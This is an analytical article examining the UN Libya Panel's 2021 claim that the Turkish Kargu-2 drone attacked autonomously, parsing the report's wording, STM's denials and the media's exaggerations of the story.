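# The Kargu-2's "fire, forget and find" mode and the claim that it needed no human oversight

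## What did the UN report say about the Kargu-2?

The Kargu-2 is a small four-rotor attack drone made by the Turkish defence company STM. A single soldier can carry it, launch it and send it diving into a target, where it explodes. It became known around the world in 2021 because of two sentences in the 548-page *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021), a United Nations document about the war there. The panel wrote that combat drones or autonomous weapons "such as" the Kargu-2 had hunted down retreating troops, and that the autonomous weapons had "a true 'fire, forget and find' capability". Many readers concluded that a machine had hunted people with no human oversight, meaning that no person controlled the attack in any way, either by setting limits before launch or by being able to approve or abort it. STM denied this, as Shephard Media reported in *Turkish drone maker denies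 autonomous strike capability*.

### The drone and the vocabulary

The Kargu-2 is a light loitering munition, a single-use drone with a warhead that can circle over an area before diving into a target. The current product page from its manufacturer, STM's *KARGU*, lists a weight of 7.7 kg with payload, a width of about 70 cm and a flight time of 30 minutes. The drone carries an anti-personnel or armour-piercing warhead, and it can fly home and land if the operator calls off the attack. The operator follows the flight on a rugged touchscreen called the ground control unit. A radio data link sends pictures to the operator and commands to the drone. STM gives the link's range as 10 km with an external antenna and 6.5 km with the built-in one. At the stated cruising speed of 20 metres per second, the drone could fly 36 km in half an hour, so the radio rather than the battery seems to limit its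 range.

Those are today's figures. Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017 Kargu 2 multi rotor attack UAV launched by STM* gave 6.2 kg, 5 km and 10 minutes for the 2017 launch model. The drones of 2020 presumably fell in between.

Most loitering munitions are sold with the promise of a human in the loop. Bode and Watts (2023) explain in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* that this means the operator must authorise the strike, watches the flight over a two-way data link and can still break off the attack. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. States have not agreed on a definition, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) used much the same one in a 2021 statement to diplomats, reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for law students. The ICRC added that the user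 of such a weapon does not choose the specific target or the precise time or place of the strike. The usual example is the Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition from the 1980s that patrols a set area and dives onto any air-defence radar it detects.

"Fire and forget" is a narrower term. Strictly, it describes a weapon that guides itself after launch to a target that a person has already chosen, but it is often used loosely. Armada International's *Weapons That Watch and Wait* (2024) calls the Harpy "fire-and-forget", although nobody picks the particular radar it hits. Brookings' *Loitering munitions preview the autonomous future of warfare* summarises a distinction from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None*. A person directs a homing missile, which then has only a short flight in which to find its target, whereas a loitering munition searches for targets and decides to engage them on its own.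 Scharre therefore treats loitering munitions as autonomous by definition, while Bode and Watts hold that most of them do not fit the category neatly, because a person releases the force. Calling a weapon a "loitering munition" therefore does not establish whether a person or the weapon chose the target.

### The war and the Panel

In April 2019, armed groups loyal to Khalifa Haftar, the commander who dominated eastern Libya, attacked Tripoli, the seat of the UN-backed Government of National Accord. By the end of that year, the front line had stopped moving. Haftar controlled the approaches to the city and had the advantage in the air, partly because Pantsir S-1 air-defence systems from the United Arab Emirates easily shot down the government's few Turkish drones.

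Turkey signed a security agreement with the Tripoli government on 27 November 2019 and sent frigates, air-defence missiles, jammers, howitzers and military advisers. On 27 March 2020 the prime minister, Faiez Serraj, announced a counter-offensive, Operation Peace Storm. Government forces retook the western coast in April and had pushed Haftar's units away from Tripoli by early June. The two sides signed a ceasefire in October.

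A UN arms embargo barred all of this equipment from Libya. The Security Council imposed the embargo in 2011 and created the Panel that year to monitor it, along with an asset freeze and a travel ban, according to Global Sanctions' *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026). That task explains much of what the Panel wrote in March 2021. To show a breach of the embargo, its six experts needed to establish that a Kargu-2 had reached Libya and who had sent it. The breach did not depend on whether an operator approved the Kargu-2's strikes.

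### Reading paragraphs 63 and 64

The famous sentences about the Kargu-2 are near the end of paragraph 63, in an account of how Turkish equipment turned the war. After describing the frigates, howitzers and rocket launchers, the Panel says that Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops were "subsequently hunted down and remotely engaged" by "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles", meaning large armed drones like the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems", for which the Panel gives the Kargu-2 as its example. The Panel also adds other loitering munitions to the list.

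Because of the "or", the sentence would be true if either a TB2 or a Kargu-2 had destroyed a convoy, so nobody can tell from it which weapon struck whom, or whether a Kargu-2 hit anything. (When the campaign group Stop Killer Robots quoted the sentence in its *Response to report of killer robots in Libya*, it replaced the combat drones and the "or" with an ellipsis.) Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, told The Verge, in comments Rešlová reprints, that long-range missiles and howitzers took part in the same fighting, which makes it harder still to assign casualties to any one system. The word "remotely" seems to mean attack from a distance, with or without a person choosing the target, since in paragraph 64 the Panel sums up the threat to Haftar's units as "remote air attacks".

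The Panel next wrote that the lethal autonomous weapons systems were programmed to strike "without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition". A weapon programmed this way may still have a data link, and the Panel did not write that the link was off during any attack. It also did not say who programmed the weapons (STM, Turkish soldiers or Libyan soldiers) or what counted as a target (a set of coordinates, a radar signal, a truck or a man). What a missing link would imply about human oversight depends heavily on what counted as a target.

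The sentence about programming may not refer to the Kargu-2 in particular. Its subject is a class of weapons, and the Kargu-2 was not the only candidate in Libya. In its table of arms transferred to the government side, the Panel also lists a Harpy, identified on 6 April 2020. The Harpy fits the description because it is designed to find and attack radars without help from an operator. The Panel did not say that it had the Harpy in mind, and the natural reading still includes the Kargu-2, the only weapon the Panel names as an example. But the Panel's labels are inconsistent. It calls the Kargu-2 a "loitering munition" in the same table and in the title of the annex on the drone, while the report's list of abbreviations has separate entries for loitering munitions and lethal autonomous weapons systems.

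Neither sentence describes a specific strike, with a date, a place, a victim or an operator's account. The experts gave details of other attacks when they had them. For the air strike that hit Tripoli's military academy on 4 January 2020, they gave the death toll and annexed a Libyan technical report that identified a Chinese-made missile from its fragments. For the explosions that killed 17 civilians in Qasr Bin Ghashir on 3 June, they gave the approximate hour and acknowledged that their imagery was too coarse to identify the ordnance. Hitoshi Nasu, a professor of international law, wrote only of a "possible use" of autonomous weapons in the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), and noted that the Panel had not said for certain that such systems killed anyone while operating without human supervision.

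The "significant casualties" in paragraph 64 are air-defence systems rather than soldiers. The Panel wrote that Haftar's retreating units faced "continual harassment" from the combat drones and the autonomous weapons, which together were proving good at defeating Pantsir S-1 systems. The next sentence begins "These suffered significant casualties, even when used in a passive electro-optical role". "These" refers to the Pantsirs, because only an air-defence system can be used in that role, in which it aims with cameras while its radar is off. Soldiers may well have died beside their Pantsirs, but the Panel gave no figure for them and did not attribute any death to a Kargu-2.

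### The evidence behind the text

The sentence about the weapon's programming has no footnote, though the next sentence, on Turkish jamming of Haftar's drones, cites a confidential source. The programming claim is covered only by footnote 43, which is attached to the heading for paragraphs 60 to 65. There the Panel lists confidential military sources, reporting by the UN mission in Libya, a policy brief from the PRIO Cyprus Centre, an article from the Middle East Institute, its own continuing analysis and "social media commentary". Readers cannot tell which of these supports the claim about the data link.

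Paragraph 63 also refers to annex 30, a single page titled "Infographic for STM Kargu-2 loitering munition". The Panel introduced its infographics as details and evidence of the major embargo violations. The annex is therefore part of the evidence that the drone reached Libya, which few people dispute, and its title doesn't indicate that it covers how the drone was programmed.

The Panel's written rules were strict. It accepted social media as evidence only if several independent or technical sources corroborated it, at least five of the six experts had to agree on the text, and evidence that might expose a source went into secure UN archives. Good evidence may therefore exist that outsiders cannot see. A confidential military source might have known how the crews set up their drones, or might have been repeating the sales literature, since STM had presented the Kargu-2 from its launch as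 a drone with autonomous and manual modes. The Panel's wording does not show which is more likely. In the same paragraph of its report, it described the identification of a Turkish Anka combat drone as only probable, but stated the claim about programming without qualification.

The Panel got little help from the people best placed to confirm or correct the claim. In paragraph 58 it complained that Turkey, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates had either not answered its enquiries about arms trafficking and supply chains or had answered without detail. Haftar's liaison officer, who might have described the attacks from the side that was targeted, joined one video call in May 2020 and answered no letters. Pandemic restrictions limited travel, and the experts visited Libya in late November 2020, months after the retreat. They held Turkey responsible for the transfer of the Kargu-2 but did not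 say whether Turks or Libyans operated it. According to the defence publisher Janes, STM announced its first export order for the Kargu only in July 2021, which suggests that the drones in Libya came from the Turkish army's own stock.

Most retellings also date the attack to March 2020, as ICRC's blog post *Loitering munitions legal rules for autonomy in weapon systems* (2023) does, but the report supports nothing more precise than spring 2020. The only March date in paragraph 63 is the 27th, when Serraj announced the offensive. (Paragraph 96 has the operation starting on the 23rd.) The hunting down came "subsequently", and Haftar's retreat ran through the spring. His forces gave up the Watiyah air base on 18 May and the outskirts of Tripoli by early June. In its table of transfers, the Panel dates the identification of the Kargu-2 to 27 May 2020. Someone may have flown the drone in Libya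 before it was identified, but neither the paragraph nor the table places one in the air in March.

The United Nations declined to comment on the report, which independent experts had written, according to the New York Times article *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*. The next report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, *Final report of the Panel of Experts* (2022), opens with a long summary that mentions cheap drones and easily modified vehicles but not the Kargu-2 or autonomous weapons. According to a footnote in the 2022 report, its references to the 2021 report include two corrigenda, so anyone relying on the 2021 report's exact wording should consult them.

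### Where "fire, forget and find" comes from

The earliest known use of "fire, forget and find" is in the Panel's March 2021 report. Writers often treat the phrase as STM's slogan, and the quotation marks around it in paragraph 63 make it look like one, but it is not on STM's current product page. Before the report, according to the ICRC post, STM advertised a drone with "both autonomous and manual modes" and deep-learning algorithms. That is a large claim about autonomy, but it does not include a promise that the operator could launch the drone and leave it to find someone to attack.

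The Panel most likely coined "fire, forget and find" by adding a word to the stock expression "fire and forget", and used quotation marks to signal the wordplay, though an older brochure or trade-fair talk containing the phrase may still turn up. The words just before it, "in effect", support this explanation because they introduce the experts' own description of what the programming amounted to. Adding "find" changes the meaning, because a fire-and-forget weapon flies to a target that a person has chosen, while one that must also "find" still has to pick its target after launch. The Panel had written only that the weapons could attack without a data link, and "find" goes further than that.

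## Does attacking without a data link mean attacking without human oversight?

A drone can attack without a data link and still be under some human oversight, because people can set limits before it takes off. Without the link, though, nobody can approve a target during the flight or call off the attack. How much control the crews in Libya gave up, if any, depends on which parts of an attack they left to the drone.

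### Where an attack needs the radio

An attack by a loitering munition has five steps.

| Step | What happens | Does it need the data link? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | The crew enters a route, an area or coordinates and sends the drone up | No |
| Search | The drone flies over the area with its sensors on | Only if a person is to watch the pictures |
| Target selection | A person or the software singles out one object | Only if a person does it |
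| Approval | A person decides, during the flight, to let the drone attack that object | Yes |
| Final dive | The drone steers into the target | Not if it can track the target itself, but calling off the dive does |

Approval is the only step that always needs the data link, and only until the operator has given the order. After that, the operator would use the link mainly to stop the attack.

Bode and Watts describe two ways an operator can control the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition with a camera, before ordering a strike. The operator sets the area where it will circle and can redirect it in flight. If the link fails before the strike order, the operator's only control is the choice of area.

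### One convoy, three arrangements

Suppose a column of army trucks is retreating along a coast road, and a crew a few kilometres away has a small attack drone.

The operator might watch the road on a screen, tap one truck and order the attack, leaving software on the drone to keep the truck in view and steer into it. If jamming cuts the link during the dive, the drone hits the truck anyway. At 150 km/h, the top attack speed in STM's 2026 Kargu brochure, a dive from 500 metres away takes 12 seconds. In that time the truck may pull up beside a bus, and without the link nobody can stop the drone. But a person chose the truck and approved the attack, so this is fire and forget in the strict sense. *KarguFPV Kamikaze Drone*, STM's brochure for a sister model, advertises an "autonomous terminal diving capability", so "autonomous" in STM's marketing can refer to the dive alone.

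The crew could instead set up a search before launch. They mark out five kilometres of the road, enter "truck" as the target type and launch the drone. Its software compares the camera images with the target type, and the drone dives on a match. Nobody approves the specific truck, and the crew may never learn which one it was. This is an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, but people still decided where and for how long it could attack, and what type of target. They could also have checked beforehand whether civilians use the road.

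The protection such a preset search gives civilians depends on the target type. The Harpy searches this way for radar signals, and Bode and Watts note that it can break off by itself if the signal disappears. A search for trucks would put civilians at greater risk than a search for air-defence radars, because few civilians own such radars but many drive trucks, and some may be fleeing along the same road as the soldiers.

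Finally, the crew could launch the drone with no meaningful limits, leaving it to attack anything its software classes as a vehicle or a person within its battery range. A person would still have launched it, but could not have foreseen whom it would hit. This differs from a preset search only in degree, because a boundary around a whole city would hardly limit whom the drone could attack, unlike one around a stretch of road that only soldiers use.

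The Panel's words "without requiring data connectivity" could describe either an attack on a truck that the operator picked on the screen or a preset search. In the first case, "attack" has to mean the final dive, because the operator needed the link until then. The word "find" suggests a preset search. "Programmed to attack targets" suggests that somebody gave the weapons instructions about what to attack, so the passage gives no particular reason to think they had no limits. If the Panel was right and meant a preset search, the crews in Libya gave up operator approval but kept whatever oversight their settings provided. The Panel did not describe those settings.

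The same words could also describe a simpler attack, in which a crew enters the coordinates of a parked vehicle and the drone flies there without needing a data link or searching for a target. This would rarely work against a moving convoy.

A working data link also does not prove that anyone approved a strike. A crew can watch a preset search on video and intervene only to call it off, so the drone attacks unless they stop it in time. Specialists call this having a human "on" the loop.

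### What STM advertised before the report

STM's early advertising often used the word "autonomous" but rarely said which step it described. MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018) reprinted company text that already included the two modes, autonomous and manual. The text's list of features included an "autonomous and precise hit", software to detect and classify objects, and a way to abort the mission in flight. sUAS News' *KARGU Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2020) carried a similar text in November 2020, less than four months before the Panel finished its report. That text still included both modes and mentioned "machine learning algorithms".

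The company was more specific in an April 2018 video, where it claimed that the drone could "autonomously Fire-and-Forget" once someone had entered the target's coordinates. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots quoted this line in a letter to Turkey's foreign minister, *KARGU Autonomous Tactical Multi-Rotor Attack* (2019). The line is the closest known STM wording to the Panel's phrase, but it lacks the word "find" and describes an attack on a target whose position a person supplies, such as a parked vehicle. According to Bode and Watts, the same video shows the drone apparently identifying a stationary pick-up truck and then striking it. In an August 2020 video, an operator selects the target and starts the attack, and the drone only performs the dive.

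Murat İkinci, then STM's chief executive, went further in September 2019, telling the newspaper Hürriyet that all the drones in a squadron had artificial intelligence and facial recognition, according to Daily Sabah's *Domestically-developed kamikaze drones to join Turkish army's inventory as of 2020* (2019). If the function worked and the crew could connect it to the attack controls, they could set a Kargu in advance to search for one person's face. Global Issues' *The Slippery Slope to Autonomous Killing Machines* (2019), an article on the Dutch peace group PAX's survey of arms companies, described facial-recognition targeting as an existing capability, saying that the drone flies to preselected coordinates and "can then select targets based on facial recognition".

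İkinci's claim is weak evidence that it could. The Daily Sabah article includes no test results, and some of it is plainly sales talk, such as the claim that 30 Kargus can destroy an entire brigade and a warship, even though each carries a warhead of little more than a kilogram.

STM's website, as it stood when the story broke in 2021, is better evidence for the preset search. Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* summarised the company's description of the autonomous mode, in which AI algorithms identify a target and the drone explodes when it reaches the target area. The summary mentions no operator approving the target. But it is a journalist's paraphrase, and software that "identifies" a target may only be drawing a box around it for a person to confirm.

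Other journalists had already described an operator in charge of the drone. In June 2020 Turkish Minute, relaying a Forbes article, reported that in standard mode an operator controlled the Kargu-2 directly from up to six miles away and that the drone locked on once a target came into view. The War Zone's *Turkey Now Has Swarming Suicide Drones It Could Export*, from the same month, called the drone's modes "semi-autonomous or manually-controlled". So STM did not invent the operator's role in response to the Panel, though neither article rules out a further mode that needed no approval.

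### The denials

Özgür Güleryüz, STM's chief executive at the time, responded to the Panel in an interview that Nikkei Asia published on 20 June 2021. He said the drone could not "select a target and attack" "unless an operator pushes the button". EurAsian Times (2021), which relayed more of the interview, reported him saying that the operator could cancel the attack at any time before the strike and that "we are not there yet" with autonomous technology. He also thought that, ethically, a human should be in the loop.

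In another statement, which Bode and Watts quote from Shephard Media, Güleryüz said that STM used its AI mostly for navigation and for telling humans, animals and vehicles apart. He concluded that the drone was "not capable of launching fully autonomous attacks on targets". That does not follow, because software that can tell a person from a vehicle is one of the things a drone would need to choose its own targets.

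İsmail Demir, who headed Turkey's defence procurement agency, also issued a denial. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, he insisted that the Turkish armed forces had a clear procedure for giving the final order and never engaged a target they could not fully identify. But he also said, "Technologically, we can put this capability on the field."

That is hard to reconcile with Güleryüz's "we are not there yet". If Demir was right, a rule that Turkish forces followed prevented autonomous attacks, and a unit can break or change a rule more easily than it can rebuild a drone. The two men also seem to disagree about navigation, which STM calls autonomous and Demir said was under human control. The English text of Demir's remarks is rough, and "can" might refer to something Turkey could develop rather than something it already had. Still, his defence rests mainly on how the armed forces give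 orders, and he did not claim that the Kargu-2 was technically unable to attack by itself.

STM then repeatedly said that a human operator controls the strike. In a press release of 21 July 2021, STM (2021) wrote that operators had complete control of every mission, "limiting the platform's autonomy to navigational purposes only". STM's *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, a brochure from the same year, states that the operator "fully" performs the strike, with a human in the loop. STM's Kargu product page still uses the same wording. *Loitering Munition KARGU Carrying Armour-Piercing Warhead Hits Target*, a later STM press release, states that the operator detects and confirms the target's location before deciding whether to strike.

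STM's newer functions are hard to reconcile with the formula. In the 2021 brochure, the company also offered KERKES, an add-on that lets drones carry out missions without satellite navigation or radio communication, and a sensor that homes in on radio transmissions. The sensor's specifications list both "Automatic Target Selection" and target selection with the user's help during the flight. A Kargu that used the automatic option to attack transmitters would work roughly like a Harpy. None of this shows what the drones of 2020 could do, because STM was still testing KERKES in July 2021 and didn't announce field tests of the Kargu with the radio sensor until 2025.

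In July 2025 STM (2025) published footage of six Kargus attacking together. The drones detected a mock vehicle and a mock group of soldiers, split into two groups by themselves and dived, three on each target. STM wrote that its swarming drones "autonomously execute coordinated attacks" and that each can make its own decisions without a central command unit. It also called the targets "designated", which suggests that a person had approved them, but it did not say when or how. On the same day, STM (2025) quoted Güleryüz calling the Kargu with the radio sensor "fully autonomous", although he added that it had dived "under operator control" in the field test. The 2026 brochure similarly combines autonomous detection of transmitters with a human in the loop for the attack.

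### How much the denials settle

Everyone who denied the claim on the record had a stake in it. STM announced its first Kargu export in the same July 2021 release in which it said the drone's autonomy was limited to navigation. By May 2025 more than ten countries were using the drone, according to Army Recognition's *Turkish company STM exports first Kargu kamikaze drone equipped with new warhead* (2025), and Janes has since reported a first sale to a European NATO member. An admission that the Kargu-2 had picked its own human targets could have deterred such buyers and raised the question of who was legally responsible for any unlawful deaths. Demir also had ties to STM, which is an affiliate of the agency he ran, and the campaigners' 2019 letter was copied to him as chairman of STM's executive board.

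Güleryüz's line about the button is also ambiguous. Read literally, it says that the operator presses the button and the drone then selects a target and attacks, which could also describe a crew starting a preset search. *Losing control of our humanity*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, addresses this kind of ambiguity, noting that "in the loop" could mean pressing a button to start an attack or even just programming a weapon for a mission. Güleryüz probably did mean that the operator approves a particular strike, given his remark about cancelling. An STM spokesperson later told reporters much the same, saying that the drone "cannot attack a target until the operator tells it to do so". But an operator can cancel only over a working link, so that part of the assurance does not cover the situation the Panel described.

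Even a candid account of the drone's design would not show how a unit used it in Libya. The most direct public testimony comes from anonymous Turkish military sources in Al-Monitor's *Turkish drone sets off international buzz over 'killer robots'* (2021). They confirmed that Kargu-2s had flown in Libya multiple times and said that the drones had operated autonomously only on the way to the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. This matches the convoy example in which the operator picks the truck. The sources are slightly more believable because they made an awkward admission, that embargoed weapons were in Libya. But they had the same reasons as Demir to deny the rest, and they offered no flight records or video.

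### The argument from latent capability

Bode and Watts treat the Kargu-2 as one example of a wider trend towards autonomy in how loitering munitions find and attack targets. They used public sources to catalogue 24 loitering munitions. All 24 appeared to have some autonomous or automated navigation, and most had a way to abort a strike. At least eight, including the Kargu-2, also seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects, and many could track a target and dive onto it with little help.

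Together, these functions cover every step of an attack except approval. Bode and Watts conclude that the weapons appear to have a "latent capability" to select and strike targets without further human intervention. On this view, the crew or the manufacturer could remove the need for the operator's approval, perhaps by changing the software, and the drone would still work. The head of AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade loitering munition, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". In a shorter article, Bode and Watts add that armies may be tempted to use such an ability when they see an advantage in it. They also warn that operators under stress may approve whatever the software suggests, which would keep a human in the loop but with very little judgement involved.

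In their case study of Libya, they compare STM's statements from before and after the Panel's report and judge that the company most likely changed its language rather than its drone. The timing supports this, but less clearly than they suggest. They note that STM dropped "autonomous" from the drone's description, but it had apparently begun to do so before the report, by August 2020, when it titled a video "Rotary Wing Attack Drone Loitering Munition System". The larger change, from describing "autonomous and manual modes" to describing autonomy for navigation only, came after the report.

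Part of the evidence for this argument is weak. Bode and Watts stress that manufacturers adjust their claims to suit their commercial interests, and they say that they could not verify the target-recognition claims they catalogued. If STM played down the Kargu-2's autonomy in 2021 to protect its reputation, it may also have exaggerated it in 2018 to attract buyers. Detecting a parked pick-up in a promotional film is also much easier than telling a military truck from a civilian one on a crowded road. Demir's remark supports their case because he had strong reason to deny that the technology existed. It makes a latent ability plausible, but does not show that the drones of 2020 had it or that it worked reliably.

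Nobody has publicly shown a Kargu-2 choosing and attacking a target without operator approval, in Libya or in a demonstration, and Bode and Watts say it is unclear whether anyone used the drone that way. This is a reason not to treat such an attack in Libya as an established fact, but it is weaker evidence that none took place, because a wrecked truck looks the same whether an operator or the software picked it. To tell which did, an investigator would need the drone's settings, a recording from the ground control unit or a credible account from the crew.

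## How did reporters and campaigners describe the weapon?

The Panel's report is dated 8 March 2021, but the press overlooked the Kargu-2 until late May, when David Hambling and Zachary Kallenborn each wrote about it. Within days, other outlets had turned their cautious articles into stories about a drone that hunted down a man without orders. Nikkei Asia published the denial by STM's chief executive on 20 June, after most of these stories had appeared.

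### Two cautious articles

Hambling, a technology journalist, had covered the Kargu for Forbes a year earlier. His New Scientist headline was "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". He repeated "may have" in the opening lines, which Future Timeline reproduces, and said it was "unclear if there were any casualties". But he also wrote that the full details of "the incident" had not been released, which suggests a particular attack with more details to come. The Panel had described no such attack. Most later reports also treated the Panel's general account of a retreat as a single event.

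Kallenborn, an American analyst of drone warfare and weapons of mass destruction, was just as careful. His 2021 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists is titled *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*. Its summary distinguishes what the drone can do, which is "operate in autonomous mode", from what it "may have been used" to do. Kallenborn wrote that this would probably be the first known killing by an AI-based autonomous weapon, but only "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack".

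He said the same in interviews. In *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters*, the New York Times quoted him as saying that the drone had clearly been in the conflict, but that it was unclear whether it had selected its own target or harmed anyone. He said the Panel "heavily implies, but does not state" that it had.

George Mason University, Kallenborn's own university, was less careful than he was. Its *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021) opens with "a drone that autonomously attacked soldiers", and then quotes Kallenborn: "We don't know if the weapon was used autonomously to attack people". He added, "but we know the weapon can". His claim about the weapon's capability was also generous, since the public evidence for it was mostly STM's advertising.

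### From "no data link" to "without being told to"

Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (29 May 2021) opens by stating, without qualification, that a drone able to select and engage targets on its own "attacked soldiers". This would be true even if an operator had controlled the attack, but few readers would notice that. The words "if confirmed" come in the next sentence.

The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* kept "may have" in its headline and first sentence, but it changed the Panel's claim. It said the drone may have attacked "without being instructed to", which suggests that the machine attacked on a whim. The Panel had written that the weapons were "programmed to attack targets" without needing a data link. Programming a weapon is a way of instructing it, and so is launching it on a preset search.

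The tabloids also dropped "may have". The New York Post's headline on 29 May was "Killer drone 'hunted down a human target' without being told to". The Panel wrote of "logistics convoys and retreating" forces, not "a human target", though the headline's inner quotation marks make the phrase look like the Panel's.

A day later, Business Insider combined several of these accounts. Zitser (2021), in *A Rogue Killer Drone ‘Hunted Down’ a Human Target*, cited the Daily Star, a British tabloid, for the claim that the drone had targeted one of Haftar's soldiers as he tried to retreat. Neither paragraph 63 nor paragraph 64 mentions an individual soldier. Zitser also repeated the New York Post's claim that the drone was in a "'highly effective' autonomous mode that required no human controller". The Panel did use the words "highly effective" in paragraph 64, but to describe the combination of combat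 drones and autonomous weapons against Pantsir air-defence systems, not a mode of the Kargu-2.

Zitser also wrote that Kallenborn had "confirmed" that this was likely the first attack of its kind, which is much stronger than "quite possibly". He described the Panel's findings as coming from a report "seen by the New Scientist", as though it had leaked, although anyone could read it online.

Upstate Drone Action, an American group opposed to armed drones, reprinted the article with an editor's note. The editor wrote "not sure I buy it as stated", and wondered why an armed drone would be flying without a target and whether the victim had been on the drone's own side. These are sensible questions about a "rogue" drone, but the Panel answered both when it wrote that the weapons were programmed to attack targets and that the retreating troops were Haftar's.

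The Post Millennial, a conservative news site that relied on the New York Post, said the event "is believed to be" the first drone attack on a human target without human input. It also conceded that "nobody is really sure" whether anyone had left the drones in autonomous mode to attack people. Military Africa (2021) stated without qualification that the drone acted without human intervention and "killed a human target without being instructed to do so". The story now involved one drone, one victim and a death, details that are absent from the Panel's account.

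### Headlines and small print at NPR and the New York Times

KPBS ran a story from the American public radio network NPR under a headline that cited the UN for the use in combat of a drone "With A Mind Of Its Own". But NPR noted that the Panel did not explicitly say that the weapon had killed anyone, and cited Jack McDonald's point that nobody could tell from the Panel's report whether the Kargu-2 had been flying autonomously or manually. This undercuts the headline, because a drone under manual control does not have a mind of its own.

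NPR also said "fire, forget and find" describes a weapon that, once fired, "can guide itself to its target". That explanation covers only "fire and forget" and leaves out the search that "find" implies.

The New York Times was more careful on 3 June. It used "May Have" in its headline, quoted the Panel's wording with the "or" between combat drones and autonomous weapons, and noted that the Panel had not reported any casualties. It also asked STM for comment but received no answer. However, it presented as the Panel's finding that the Kargu-2 "was used as soldiers tried to flee", although the "or" leaves open whether the Kargu-2 attacked those soldiers.

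### The Verge's correction and its own mistake

The most thorough early correction came the same day from the technology journalist James Vincent. In The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?*, he traced the coverage to two paragraphs in the Panel's report and to Hambling's article about them. He pointed out that later reports had dropped Hambling's caveats, citing, for example, the headline "Autonomous drone attacked soldiers in Libya all on its own". He wrote that the Panel had not said outright that autonomous robots killed people without human supervision. It was also unclear whether the attacks took place without a data link.

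But Vincent made an error of his own. He wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" from the drone attacks, whereas the casualties in paragraph 64 are the Pantsir systems. The error matters because it implies that soldiers died, which the Panel never reported, and readers would trust his article as the sober version. Rešlová reprints both texts on the same page of the teaching case for law students.

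Other outlets also added deaths or injuries to the UN report's account. George Mason University wrote that, according to the report, the drone had contributed to the casualties. Middle East Eye's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya* attributes that claim to "UN experts" in its headline, but acknowledges further down that the Panel had not explicitly said that the drone killed anyone.

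Middle East Eye contacted the Panel, which few others seem to have done. It asked the coordinator, Lipika Majumdar Roy Choudhury, how the autonomous weapons in Libya differed from other loitering munitions, but had received no reply when the article was published. An answer could have clarified whether the experts meant that the Kargu-2 had searched for its own targets or had only used a grander term for an ordinary loitering munition.

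### Specialists who saw nothing new

Ulrike Franke, a drone specialist at the European Council on Foreign Relations, doubted that the Kargu-2's use was a first. "How is this the first time of anything?" she asked on Twitter, in a post that The Verge quoted. Armies had already used loitering munitions, most notably in the 2020 war between Armenia and Azerbaijan over Nagorno-Karabakh. She thought it was new for a UN report to call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. She also told the New York Times that the Panel had not said how independently the drone acted or how much human oversight there was.

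Her point about the label is strong because the Panel itself used two labels for the Kargu-2. Her point about precedent is weaker. Loitering munitions were used in earlier wars, but manufacturers sell most of them with a human in the loop, so their use does not show that any of them selected a person to attack.

Kallenborn replied, in effect, that the type of sensor matters. He told The Verge that older loitering munitions typically respond to radar, and "a kid walking down the street" doesn't carry a powerful radar. Software that picks targets from camera images might mistake the child for a soldier. This explains why an autonomous attack by a Kargu-2 would matter, but it is not evidence that one took place.

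*Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, fell between the two. It says it is "impossible to say" whether the world had crossed a threshold. If the drones could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by features such as faces, they would meet most definitions of an autonomous weapon. If they only locked onto objects and tracked them by camera, they were closer to a heat-seeking missile. The commentary also points out that programming a weapon for a mission is itself "a form of human control", which the "without being told to" stories missed. It is less careful about the attack itself, assuming that Kargu-2s struck a retreating column.

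In *Kargu-2 debate raises awareness of autonomous weapons*, the Canadian peace research group Project Ploughshares wrote that the attention the story received that summer had surprised experts, and that it was not certain that the drone had acted autonomously or harmed anyone. It also recorded a Turkish denial that got much less coverage than the original story. At informal online talks held between 28 June and 2 July, a Turkish delegate said that the Panel was wrong and that the Kargu-2 was remotely controlled. The talks were linked to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss rules for autonomous weapons. Ploughshares cautioned that, because the talks were informal, the delegate's statement was not necessarily Turkey's official position.

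### What the campaigners claimed

Claims varied among the groups that wanted a treaty. Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, said the Panel had "revealed that autonomous weapons systems have been used in Libya" and that the technology was "being used without regulation". The Panel's label "lethal autonomous weapons systems" gave the coalition some basis for this, but the label alone does not show that any weapon attacked without operator approval.

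Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, tweeted that "Killer robot proliferation has begun" and called on world leaders to act against cheap "slaughterbots". The word comes from *Slaughterbots*, a short film the institute released in 2017, in which swarms of small drones use facial recognition to find and kill chosen people.

The American magazine Reason quoted the tweet and carried the comparison into its headline. Reason's *Autonomous 'Slaughterbot' Drones Reportedly Attack Libyans Using Facial Recognition Tech* joins two separate claims. The Panel's account of the attacks does not mention facial recognition, which comes from Murat İkinci's 2019 interview with Hürriyet about STM's drones. İkinci had not been talking about Libya. (Reason also gave the drones' weight as "less than 70 kilograms", which is true but about ten times too generous.)

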